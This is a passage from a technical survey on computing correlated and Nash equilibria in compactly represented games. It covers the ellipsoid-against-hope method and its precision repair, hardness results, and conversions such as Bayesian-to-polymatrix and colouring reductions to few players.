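For example, the rates $a = 1$, $b = 3$ and $c = d = 2$ lead player 1 to play heads with probability 3/4 and player 2 to play heads with probability 1/2. Averaging the four conditions, each weighted by the probability of its profile, gives $(c - d)/4 \ge 1$, which the proposed rates violate because $c = d$.

The ellipsoid method needs exactly this kind of information. It keeps an ellipsoid, a many-dimensional oval, that would have to contain a solution if there were one. The full procedure is:

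1. Take the centre of the ellipsoid as the proposed rates.
2. Calculate each player's settled probabilities. Together they form a product distribution, in which the players randomise independently.
3. Average the conditions with this distribution, which gives a single condition that the centre violates.
4. Cut off the part of the ellipsoid that violates the averaged condition, enclose the rest in a smaller ellipsoid, and return to step 1.
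5. Stop when the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution, which happens after polynomially many rounds.
6. Solve a small linear program for weights that make the averaged conditions contradict one another. Scaled to add up to 1, these weights mix the product distributions into a correlated equilibrium.

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden call this method "ellipsoid against hope" because the search is certain to fail and only the record of its steps is useful. To use the result, the intermediary picks one of the product distributions at random according to the weights, then draws each player's action independently from it.

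### The polynomial expectation property

Writing down an averaged condition requires computing expected payoffs. If $x$ is the product distribution, the coefficient of $y^p_{ij}$ is the probability that $p$ plays $i$, multiplied by the difference between $p$'s expected payoffs from $j$ and from $i$. A class of games has the polynomial expectation property if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute any player's expected payoff when the players randomise independently. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden prove that their method works for every class of polynomial type with this property.

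Expected payoffs can be calculated in polynomial time in all the main representations with local tables. In a graphical game, the algorithm goes through the player's one local table. In polymatrix and hypergraphical games, it goes through each of the player's small tables and adds the results. The calculation has one term for every entry in the player's tables, so the work is proportional to the size of the description. The argument for hypergraphical games also applies to multi-hypermatrix games. Adding players to the counts one at a time works for anonymous and congestion games, as it did for action-graph games. Circuit games are an exception, because their expected payoffs are #P-hard to calculate.

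#### The largest payoff instead of the sum

Howard Dai showed in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* that polymatrix games in which a player receives the largest of its pairwise payoffs have the polynomial expectation property. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had mentioned these games as one simple class that did not seem to have it. For a fixed action of the player, Dai's algorithm goes through the possible pairwise payoffs from highest to lowest and calculates the probability that each one is the maximum.

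Suppose one neighbour gives the player 5 with probability 0.3 and 1 otherwise, and another gives 4 or 2 with equal probability. The maximum is 5 with probability 0.3, 4 with probability 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and 2 with probability 0.35. The expected payoff is 1.5 + 1.4 + 0.7 = 3.6. For $n$ players with $m$ actions each, the running time is of order $n^2 m^2 \log m$, although the opponents have about $m^n$ combinations of actions.

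Dai notes that the property is also easy to prove when only a fixed number of the highest pairwise payoffs count, as in the highest plus half the third highest. He leaves open weighted sums in which any number of the sorted payoffs may count. The property holds for these too, by the counting method from the chat-program game. The $k$-th highest payoff is at most $v$ exactly when fewer than $k$ neighbours give more than $v$, and the probability of that is easy to calculate one neighbour at a time. However, calculating the expected payoff is NP-hard if the rule for combining payoffs is an arbitrary logical formula, because the expected payoff is then positive only if the formula has a solution.

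It is also unclear whether a game needs the property at all. Dai points out that the final linear program requires only a way to check whether a proposed mixture is an equilibrium and, if it is not, to find a violated condition.

Simple learning rules can find approximate correlated equilibria without computing expected payoffs. In a rule by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell, players repeat the game and switch to another action with a probability proportional to their regret at not having played it before. The empirical distribution of play approaches the set of correlated equilibria. Each round uses only the payoffs of single profiles, so the rule works even for circuit games with few actions per player. However, the number of rounds grows like a power of $1/\epsilon$, while the ellipsoid method takes time polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$, so only the ellipsoid method is practical for gaining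 ten more decimal places of precision.

### A precision flaw and its repair

In 2010 Noah Stein, Pablo Parrilo and Asuman Ozdaglar found that the original method can fail to produce an exact equilibrium. Their example is a symmetric three-player game with two actions per player and rational payoffs. For a symmetric game, the method produces a mixture of product distributions in which all players use the same probabilities. The example has only one correlated equilibrium of this form, and its probabilities are irrational, so no algorithm that outputs fractions can produce it exactly.

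The cause is in step 5. How small the ellipsoid must become depends on how many digits the conditions contain. An averaged condition can need many more digits than an original one, so a run long enough to rule out solutions of the full system may be too short to prove that the averaged conditions contradict one another. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden had noticed this problem and rounded the probabilities to avoid it, but rounding is not enough for an exact answer, and they later acknowledged the flaw. A slightly modified version by Stein and his co-authors finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in $\log(1/\epsilon)$.

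In *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown repaired the method by replacing each averaged condition with one of the original conditions. If the average gain over a product distribution is zero, some profile has a gain of zero or less and so violates its condition. The algorithm finds such a profile by fixing the players' actions one at a time, keeping the average gain over the remaining players at or below zero. In the matching-pennies example, the average stays at zero if player 1 plays heads. If player 2 then plays tails, the gain is $a - d = -1$, so the new cut is $a - d \ge 1$. For twenty players with two actions each, the algorithm calculates at most 40 such averages instead of searching about a million profiles.

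The original conditions have short coefficients, so the standard theory of the ellipsoid method applies and gives an exact correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities on at most 41 profiles. This equilibrium need not treat the players alike, even in a symmetric game, so the counterexample does not apply to it. It is also easier to check than a mixture of products, because the check only requires payoffs for the listed profiles and for deviations from them by a single player.

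The guarantee is more theoretical than practical. The bound on the number of rounds is of order $N^6 \ln u$, where $u$ is the largest payoff and $N$ is the sum of the squares of the players' numbers of actions. For the twenty players, $N$ is 80 and $N^6$ is about 260 billion. Jiang and Leyton-Brown say their estimates can be improved, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden list finding a faster method as an open problem.

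### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

Linear programming can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff when the game is given as a payoff table. The ellipsoid method does not extend to this problem in compact games. Making total payoff the objective adds each profile's total payoff to its dual condition. Even when all switching rates are zero, checking these conditions requires deciding whether any profile's total payoff exceeds a given number, which is often NP-hard.

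Finding a correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard even for bipartite graphical games with small neighbourhoods. To prove this, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden build a game from a logical formula with three variables in each clause and each variable in at most five clauses. Each variable and each clause becomes a player. Variable players choose "true" or "false" and always earn nothing. Each clause player names one of its three variables and earns 1 if that variable's value makes the clause true. An equilibrium whose total payoff equals the number of clauses exists exactly when the formula has a solution. Finding some equilibrium is easy, since the variable players can choose anything and the clause players can then respond, so the difficulty comes from requiring the highest total payoff.

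Barman and Ligett (2015), in *Finding Any Nontrivial Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Is Hard*, prove that in games with a short description, it is NP-hard to find even a correlated equilibrium with a higher total payoff than the worst one. They take a game in which it is hard to find a profile whose total payoff reaches a target, share the total equally among the players, and add a safe action for everyone. Everyone playing safe is a poor equilibrium, and a better one exists exactly when some profile in the original game reaches the target. Because the players share the total, each player's payoff in the new game depends on everyone's actions, so this proof doesn't rule out useful approximations in sparse graphical games.

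#### Trees and bounded treewidth

The best correlated equilibrium of a graphical game is easy to find when the graph is a tree. A player's incentives depend only on the probabilities of the action combinations in its neighbourhood, so Kakade and colleagues use these as the unknowns. For twenty players in a line with two actions each, that means 152 unknowns, as many as there are payoff entries, instead of 1,048,576. The probabilities must satisfy the incentive conditions, and overlapping neighbourhoods must have the same probabilities for the joint actions of the players they share.

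The intermediary can always join these local probabilities into one distribution by drawing the actions in one neighbourhood and then moving outwards, drawing each new player's action given the ones already drawn nearby. Because the problem is a linear program, the optimum has rational probabilities if the payoffs are rational, whereas the best Nash equilibrium on a tree can have irrational ones.

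On a ring, local probabilities can agree wherever they overlap and still not come from any joint distribution. Suppose five players stand in a ring and each earns a point for every neighbour who chooses a different action. Let every three adjacent players choose 010 or 101 with probability 1/2 each. These local probabilities agree on all overlaps, and each player appears to earn 2, for a total of 10. But actions cannot alternate all the way around a ring of five, so the true maximum total is 8.

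For graphs of bounded treewidth, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden add the missing conditions as needed, using the ellipsoid method a second time to find violated ones by working through the bags of players. They also solve the problem for anonymous games, where every player may affect every other. The linear program for the chat-program game has 800 unknowns, one for each combination of a player, that player's action and the number of other users, plus 21 for the total number of users.

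#### What changes when payoffs are added

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's method groups the other players' profiles into classes that give a player the same payoffs, with separate unknowns for each class. In a graphical game, a player has at most as many classes as entries in their local payoff table. In a polymatrix game, where payoffs are sums of pairwise payoffs, there can be far more classes than table entries. If twenty neighbours can each add a different amount from 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on to a player's payoff, the player has 1,048,576 possible totals, although the pairwise tables have only 80 entries. Bernhard von Stengel observed that finding the best correlated equilibrium in polymatrix games is NP-hard.

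The earlier game in which neighbours earn a point each for choosing different actions shows this. Its highest total payoff is twice the size of a maximum cut. A profile that achieves this payoff is an equilibrium, because any switch that benefited a player would also enlarge the cut. The total payoff of the best correlated equilibrium therefore gives the size of a maximum cut.

Large numbers of totals are not always an obstacle, though. In a polymatrix game, the incentive condition for a switch from $i$ to $j$ is

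$$\sum_{q \ne p} \sum_b \left[u_{pq}(i,b) - u_{pq}(j,b)\right] x_{pq}(i,b) \ge 0,$$

where $x_{pq}(i,b)$ is the probability that $p$ plays $i$ and $q$ plays $b$. Only the probabilities for pairs matter. On a tree, pair probabilities that agree about each player can always be joined into one distribution, so the player with twenty neighbours needs only 80 unknowns.

When payoffs are sums over hyperedges of three players, finding the best correlated equilibrium can be hard even if the graph of who depends on whom is a star. In the earlier construction where one player's payoff counts the edges of a cut, only that player depends on anyone else, yet its highest payoff is the size of a maximum cut. The relevant graph for such games joins all players who share a hyperedge. If its treewidth is bounded, a linear program over the bags of a tree decomposition finds the best equilibrium.

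### Equilibria that follow the structure of the game

Kakade and colleagues proved that for every correlated equilibrium of a graphical game, there is another with the same payoffs that is a product of factors, one for each neighbourhood. The two equilibria give the same probabilities to the joint actions in each neighbourhood, and these probabilities determine every player's payoffs and incentives. The factors take no more space than the local payoff tables.

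Their argument can fail when some profiles have probability zero. Suppose four players stand in a ring and each of the 16 profiles except 0000 and 0111 has probability 1/14. No other distribution has the same probabilities in all four neighbourhoods. To exclude 0000, some factor must be zero when its three players all choose 0. But that factor would also exclude the profile in which only the remaining player chooses 1, which should have probability 1/14. Products of factors can still approximate this distribution as closely as we like, because we can first give every profile a tiny positive probability.

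Laura Arditti refined the factorisation for games on forward directed hypergraphs. Each directed hyperedge from player $i$ to a group $J$ corresponds to the ordinary hyperedge $\{i\} \cup J$, and one factor for each of these ordinary hyperedges is enough, even if a player's whole neighbourhood is much larger.

The gain is clearest when payoffs are sums of two-player games. Suppose A, B and C stand in a line and earn a point for each neighbour they match. The intermediary chooses B's action by a fair coin toss and gives A and C a shared action that matches B's with probability 3/4. This is a correlated equilibrium. A factor for B's neighbourhood would preserve the correlation between A's and C's actions, because that neighbourhood contains all three players.

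With pairwise factors, the intermediary instead draws A's and C's actions separately, each matching B's with probability 3/4. A and C then agree 5/8 of the time, but the joint probabilities for each pair that plays a game stay the same, so nobody's payoff or incentives change. If B had a parity payoff, it would depend on whether A and C match, and drawing their actions separately might no longer give an equilibrium. Pairwise factors save as much space as pairwise payoff tables do.

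If the hypergraph describes the game only up to strategic equivalence, the new distribution is still an equilibrium but may change expected payoffs. For example, a player might receive a bonus whenever two others match, whatever the player does. Drawing those two players' actions separately would change how often they match, and therefore the player's expected bonus.

### Where tractability ends

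Correlated equilibria can lose their computational advantage when constraints link the players' choices. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2025), in *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games*, study games in which each player's available strategies depend on what the others do, as when firms share a limited resource. They prove that finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in these games is PPAD-complete, even with two players.

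Their proof starts from polymatrix games, but two players show the idea. The players' payoffs add up to zero, and player 1 must use each action as often as player 2 does. Let $h$ be their common mixed strategy and $B$ the table of player 2's payoffs. When we add the two players' equilibrium conditions, the payoffs from correlated play cancel and leave

$$h^{\top} B h \ge h^{\top} B y \quad \text{for every mixed strategy } y.$$

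So $h$ is a best response to itself, which is a Nash condition. With a suitable table $B$, finding such an $h$ is PPAD-hard. *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games* shows that "constant-expectation" correlated equilibria are also PPAD-hard to find, even in polymatrix games with two actions and at most three neighbours per player.

Computing a correlated equilibrium can also become intractable when players have too many actions to list. In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) study games in which each player chooses a point in a high-dimensional region. In their basic two-player game, player 1 wants its point $x$ to be close to player 2's point $y$, and player 2 wants $y$ to be close to $f(x)$ for some function $f$. In a pure Nash equilibrium $x = y = f(x)$, so $x$ is a fixed point of $f$, and finding a fixed point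 is PPAD-hard in general.

In a correlated equilibrium, each player's best response is an average over the other player's possible actions. Every point recommended to player 1 is therefore an average of values of $f$ at recommended points. Anagnostides and colleagues call a finite set of such points a fixed set. For example, if $f$ rotates a square by 90 degrees, the four corners form a fixed set, although the only fixed point is the centre. A fixed set can thus be easier to find than a fixed point.

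To restore the difficulty, they replace $f$ with a function that moves each point only a small fraction of the way to $f(x)$. A short cycle of small steps must stay in a small region, and its steps must cancel out, which is possible only near a fixed point. For sets that are not cycles, they run several copies with different step sizes at once. They conclude that correlated equilibria are PPAD-hard to find when the list of profiles is limited to polynomial length and the error must be small enough relative to that length. The limit on length matters because applying $f$ repeatedly produces an approximate fixed set with about $1/\epsilon$ points.

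The result also covers games on explicitly described polytopes, with payoffs that are linear in each player's own strategy. The proof requires an exponentially small error, but a polynomially small error is enough if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture holds. The result does not affect graphical, polymatrix or hypergraphical games, whose descriptions list every action.

Games played in stages, called extensive-form games, lie between these cases, because a strategy must specify a move for every situation and the number of strategies can be exponential. In *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games*, Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) list computing a correlated equilibrium of these games as an open problem. They do rule out one approach, because any general learning algorithm needs exponentially many rounds to bring a player's average regret about switching strategies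 down to a polynomially small level. If players may deviate only by linear changes to their strategies, polynomial-time algorithms exist for extensive-form games too.

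## Conversions that keep the equilibria but change the players

Converting a graphical game into a hypergraphical one leaves every player's payoff in every profile unchanged, so the equilibria are the same. Other conversions build a new game, often with different players, whose equilibria can be translated back to the original. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) describes such a conversion as two polynomial-time functions. The function $f$ turns a game $G$ into a new game $f(G)$, and $g$ turns any equilibrium of $f(G)$ into an equilibrium of $G$. A fast algorithm for finding an equilibrium of the new game therefore gives a fast algorithm for finding one of the original.

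Goldberg's survey gives a small example that turns any two-player game into a symmetric one. Each player chooses a role, row or column, and an action for that role. If the roles differ, the two play the original game in those roles; otherwise both get zero. Adding a constant to the original payoffs makes them all positive, so in equilibrium the players cannot both always choose the same role. Suppose that in an equilibrium player 1 chooses the row role with probability 0.5, playing action 1 with total probability 0.2 and action 2 with 0.3, and player 2 sometimes chooses the column role. Dividing player 1's probabilities by 0.5 gives the row strategy (0.4, 0.6), and rescaling player 2's column probabilities in the same way completes an equilibrium of the original game. With two actions per player, the payoff table grows from 8 entries to 32. Every original equilibrium appears at least twice,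 because the players can swap roles.

A conversion has to come with a proof that $g$ works, because comparing the two games afterward can be very hard. Conitzer reports that deciding whether two games with three or more players have the same best responses is co-NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution.

### A player for every type

In a Bayesian game, each player has a private type, drawn at random, and the types affect the payoffs. Players know the probability of every combination of types, but each learns only their own type before choosing an action.

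Suppose that in the game of chicken, driver 2 is in a hurry with probability 1/4, and driver 1 cannot tell. Being in a hurry lowers a driver's payoff from stopping by 3, from 4 or 1 to 1 or −2, so going is always better for that driver. A strategy for driver 2 is now a plan that gives an action for each type, such as "stop if patient, go if in a hurry". The plans can be listed as actions in an ordinary payoff table, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of types. With ten types and two actions, each player has $2^{10}$ = 1,024 plans, and a table for two players has 2 × 1,024² = 2,097,152 entries.

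Howson and Rosenthal avoid this table in *Bayesian Equilibria of Finite Two-Person Games with Incomplete Information* (1974) by making every type a separate player. Type $\theta_1$ of player 1 plays a two-player game against each type $\theta_2$ of player 2, with payoffs

$$P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1)\; u_1(a_1, a_2;\, \theta_1, \theta_2),$$

where $P(\theta_2 \mid \theta_1)$ is the probability that player 1 gives to facing $\theta_2$ after learning its own type. The payoffs of player 2's types have the same form. Types of the same player play no game with each other, and each type adds up its payoffs, so the result is a polymatrix game.

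The two drivers become three players, one for driver 1 and one for each type of driver 2. Driver 1's usual payoffs are multiplied by 3/4 against the patient type and by 1/4 against the type in a hurry. Both types of driver 2 know whom they face, so they keep their full payoffs.

| Driver 1 | Patient type stops | Patient type goes | Hurried type stops | Hurried type goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **stop** | 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.25 |
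| **go** | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 0 |

In the mixed equilibrium, the hurried type always goes, the patient type goes with probability 1/3, and driver 1 goes with probability 1/2. Driver 1 earns 2.5 from either action. Averaged over its two types, driver 2 goes half the time, as in ordinary chicken.

The construction works because a player's action as one type doesn't affect its payoff as another. A plan is therefore optimal exactly when it chooses an optimal action for every type that can occur, which is the equilibrium condition of the polymatrix game. If every type has positive probability, the equilibria of the two games match one to one. This match can fail when the game is written as a table of plans, because different mixtures of plans can give every type the same action probabilities.

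If each of the two players in the Bayesian game has ten types and two actions, the polymatrix game has 20 players and 100 two-player games with 8 entries each, or 800 entries. The Bayesian game already needs a separate table for every pair of types, so the conversion adds no payoff entries. It also allows the use of methods for polymatrix games, including the algorithm Howson had published two years earlier.

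#### Which payoffs to give the types

The tutorial for gtnash, a Python library for solving games, converts a Bayesian game with two types for player 1 and three for player 2. The result has five players, one for each type, and six two-player games. The conversion makes the original players' identical interests look different. For one combination of types and actions, both players originally earn −3, but their types earn −0.6 and −1 after the conversion, because player 1 gives player 2's type probability 1/5 and player 2 gives player 1's type probability 1/3.

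An alternative is to weight each table by the joint probability of the two types. That probability is 1/10 here, so both types earn −0.3. This multiplies all of a type's payoffs by the same number, so the exact equilibria don't change. The payoffs of a player's types then add up to the player's overall expected payoff, so a zero-sum Bayesian game becomes a zero-sum polymatrix game, which linear programming can solve.

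Approximate equilibria do depend on the weights. Suppose a type that occurs with probability 0.01 could gain 0.5 by switching. Conditional probabilities keep this gain at 0.5, but joint probabilities reduce it to 0.005, so a 0.01-Nash equilibrium can leave that type playing badly.

The conversion also changes the correlated equilibria. In the original game, an intermediary recommends a whole plan, with an action for each of the player's types. The player therefore learns what it would have been told as another type, which can reveal something about the advice to the opponent. In the polymatrix game, each type hears only its own recommendation, so more distributions can be correlated equilibria.

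### More players and vaguer beliefs

With more than two players, every combination of types becomes a hyperedge that contains one type of each player. If there are $n$ players with $t$ types and $m$ actions each, the hypergraphical game has $nt$ players, $t^n$ hyperedges and

$$n\,(tm)^n$$

entries, while the table of plans has $n\,(m^t)^n$. Three players with ten types and two actions need 24,000 entries instead of about 3.2 billion.

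This removes the exponential growth in the number of types, but not in the number of players. A game with twenty players, each with two types and two actions, still needs about 22 trillion entries. The table of plans has exactly as many, because each player has four plans and also four combinations of a type and an action.

A Bayesian game with many players therefore needs local structure of its own. In another example from the gtnash tutorial, four players, each with two types and two actions, play two local games of three players. The conversion creates one player for each type of each original player, which gives eight players. It also creates one hyperedge for each of the eight combinations of types in each local game, which gives 16 hyperedges of three players and 384 entries. Without the local structure, the conversion would give 16 hyperedges of four players and 1,024 entries. *On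 Hypergraphical Bayesian Games* (Fargier, Jourdan and Sabbadin, 2022) studies such games.

The tutorial also gives an example of how much faster a solver can be when it uses the game's structure. It converts a three-player Bayesian game with pairwise interactions into a six-player polymatrix game, which Howson's algorithm solves in about 5 milliseconds. Two methods that work on the full payoff table take about 0.6 and 1.7 seconds. This is one small example, and the methods differ in more than how they represent the game.

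*Games of Incomplete Information* (Pomeret-Coquot, Fargier and Martin-Dorel, 2022) extends the theorem to any number of players and to beliefs that are not ordinary probabilities. A Dempster-Shafer belief function lets a player give weight to a set of possibilities without dividing that weight among them. For example, driver 1 might give weight 0.6 to "patient" and 0.4 to "patient or in a hurry". If driver 1 judges the undecided part by its worst case, the payoff there for going is 5 when both types of driver 2 would stop, and 0 otherwise. This payoff depends on the two types jointly, so the game needs a hyperedge of three players even though there are only two drivers.

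The sets can make the hyperedges large, but the conversion stays polynomial if no set contains more than a fixed number of type combinations. *Bel-Games* (2023), by the same three authors, gives three proofs of the extended theorem, all checked with the proof assistant Coq.

### A few players who act for many

In 2005, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou converted a graphical game into an ordinary payoff table for a few players, each acting for many of the original ones. Howson and Rosenthal's conversion goes in the opposite direction, splitting one player into many.

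Suppose twenty players stand in a line and each has two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1. The conversion has four steps:

1. Colour the players so that all members of any neighbourhood have different colours. On the line, the colours can repeat in the order red, blue, green, yellow. (Three would be enough, but step 4 needs an even number.)
2. Appoint one representative for each colour. A representative acts for five players, and its move is to name one of them together with an action for that player. It therefore has ten actions.
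3. If a representative names a player and the other representatives happen to name all of that player's neighbours, it receives the player's payoff for the named actions. Otherwise it receives nothing from this part of the game.
4. Number the five players of each colour from 1 to 5, and add a side game between red and blue. If they name players with the same number, red wins 100 and blue loses 100. Green and yellow play the same side game.

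Without the side games, a representative could name only the players who bring in the most, and the others would have no strategy. The side game is a form of matching pennies with five choices. In its only equilibrium, both sides name every number equally often. If blue named a number too rarely, red would stop naming it, and blue could then safely name it more often. The payoffs from step 3 change these frequencies only slightly. With stakes of 100, each player is named with a probability between 0.19 and 0.21.

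To translate an equilibrium back, we take the probability of each action given that the representative names a particular player. If it names player 5 with probability 0.2, and names player 5 and picks "buy" with probability 0.08, then player 5 buys with probability 0.08/0.2 = 0.4. The chance that player 5's neighbours are named, about 1/25, is the same whichever action the representative picks for player 5. It scales both actions' payoffs equally, so the better action in the new game is also the better one in the graphical game. The translated equilibrium is therefore exact, even though the representatives do not name everyone equally often.

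The table has 4 × $10^4$ = 40,000 entries, compared with 152 for the graphical game and nearly 21 million for the full payoff table of the twenty players. In general, $r$ representatives who each act for $n/r$ players need

$$r \left(\frac{mn}{r}\right)^{r}$$

entries. This is polynomial in $n$ if $r$ is fixed. When every player has at most $d$ neighbours, $d^2 + 1$ colours are always enough, because at most $d^2$ others are within two steps. Goldberg and Papadimitriou also turned ordinary payoff tables into sparse graphical games, and by combining the two conversions they reduced any number of players to four.

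#### What the representatives hide

The side games rule out pure equilibria in the new game. Even if the original twenty-player game has a pure equilibrium, the representatives can reach it only by naming players at random, so the new table can't be used to tell whether the original game has one.

Every mixed equilibrium of the graphical game corresponds to at least one equilibrium of the table. If we fix each player's action probabilities at their equilibrium values, the representatives only have to choose how often to name each player. This is itself a finite game, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. It may have several, however, so counting the equilibria of the table does not count those of the graphical game.

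The conversion preserves approximation least well. Suppose player 5 could gain 0.1 by changing its strategy. Its representative benefits only when it names player 5 and the others name both neighbours, which has probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The gain shrinks to 0.0008, or about 0.000008 once the payoff scale, now 101 units long, is rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An algorithm would need that precision on the four-player table to guarantee an error of 0.1 on the line. Hardness for a constant error in sparse games therefore does not carry over to a constant error in small tables through this conversion.

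### From three players to two

Ortiz points out that game theorists had a similar result much earlier. In 1979 Bubelis reduced any payoff table with $n$ players to one with three, in polynomial time. Colouring works directly from the local tables, but Bubelis's method starts from the full table, which has about $10^{32}$ numbers for a graphical game with a hundred players and two actions each.

Bubelis's reduction is algebraic, and Goldberg explains that it preserves properties such as the degree of the equilibrium probabilities, which is the lowest degree of a polynomial with integer coefficients that has the probability as a root. An equilibrium involving $\sqrt{2}$ therefore stays irrational. This is also why the method cannot reduce games to two players, since a two-player game with rational payoffs always has a rational equilibrium.

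The hardness proofs for two-player games avoid this obstacle by requiring only an approximate equilibrium of the starting game and by choosing that game carefully. As Goldberg describes them, the proofs first express a hard fixed-point problem as an arithmetic circuit. They then construct a graphical game that simulates the circuit, with players' probabilities representing its numbers, much as in the Pure-Circuit proofs. A gate that multiplies two computed numbers needs a player whose payoff depends jointly on both inputs. Circuits without such gates are powerful enough for the proof, and each player in the games that simulate them has a payoff that is a sum of payoffs from two-player games.

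Two representatives are enough when payoffs are sums over pairs of players. A representative can then collect a player's payoff from one neighbour at a time, without waiting until all the neighbours are named. This lets neighbours of the same player share a representative, and only players who are directly joined need different ones. For a polymatrix game on the line of twenty, one representative acts for the ten players in odd positions and the other for the ten in even positions. Each representative has 20 actions, so the table has 2 × 20 × 20 = 800 entries.

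The translation is not exact, because two neighbours of a player may be named with slightly different probabilities, which gives their influence slightly unequal weights. Suppose the stakes are 1,000 and each original player's pairwise payoffs are never negative and add up to at most 1. Every player is then named with a probability between 0.099 and 0.101, each neighbour's weight is off by at most 1 per cent, and the translated strategies form a 0.02-Nash equilibrium at worst. Higher stakes reduce the error but also widen the range of payoffs.

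Researchers proved hardness for four, three and two players in quick succession, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the two-player result. Chen and his co-authors reduce the fixed-point problem to a two-player game without a graphical game in between, but they use the same kind of side game. Goldberg's survey describes it as matching pennies in which every action has a duplicate. The stakes fix the total probability of each pair of duplicates, and the split within the pair encodes the number.

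A reduction from three players to two also cannot guarantee strategies close to an exact equilibrium. Goldberg cites Etessami and Yannakakis's result that an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of a three-player game can be as far as possible from every exact equilibrium, even when $\epsilon$ is exponentially small.

### Players for the edges

An appendix to *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* adds players for a different reason, to lower the treewidth that an algorithm must handle. The paper studies groups of players who deviate together. Its algorithm looks for a distribution over action profiles that minimizes the largest average gain of any permitted coalition. The running time is exponential in the treewidth of a graph that joins any two players who both influence the same player's payoff. Under a standard conjecture about logical formulas, some exponential dependence on this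 treewidth is unavoidable.

The search for pure equilibria used the same graph, whose treewidth can be far larger than that of the interactions. For a polymatrix game on a star with one central player and 100 others, the treewidth is 100 instead of 1.

To fix this, the construction gives each payoff table its own player. For every edge between $i$ and $j$, it adds two edge players with a single action each. One receives the payoff $i$ used to get from the game with $j$, and the other receives the payoff $j$ used to get. The original players keep their actions but always receive zero. Each payoff depends on the choices of at most two original players, so the treewidth of the algorithm's graph becomes the larger of 2 and the treewidth of the original interactions. For the star, it falls from 100 to 2. If each original player has two actions, the largest bag has four combinations of actions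 instead of $2^{101}$.

If a coalition contains $i$, it must also contain every edge player who receives one of $i$'s former payoffs, and the average gain is still taken over the original players only. With these rules, every distribution over profiles gives the same largest average gain in both games. Moving payoffs to the edge players is harmless here because the algorithm only adds up the gains of a coalition's members. It does not make pure equilibria easier to find on a star, where the difficulty is comparing the centre's total payoffs.

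The paper calls the two games strategically equivalent, although they don't give each player the same gains from switching, as equivalence usually requires. In the new game, the original players are indifferent among all outcomes and the edge players have no choice to make, so no player can gain by switching alone and every profile is a Nash equilibrium.

The new game is also a fairly small graphical game. If twenty players with two actions each all interact in pairs, the version with a directed graph has 380 edge players with four payoff entries each and twenty original players with two zero entries each, for a total of 1,560. Converting the same polymatrix game to graphical form while keeping its players and payoffs takes 20,971,520 entries. The new game can be this much smaller only because no single player in it has the incentives of an original player.
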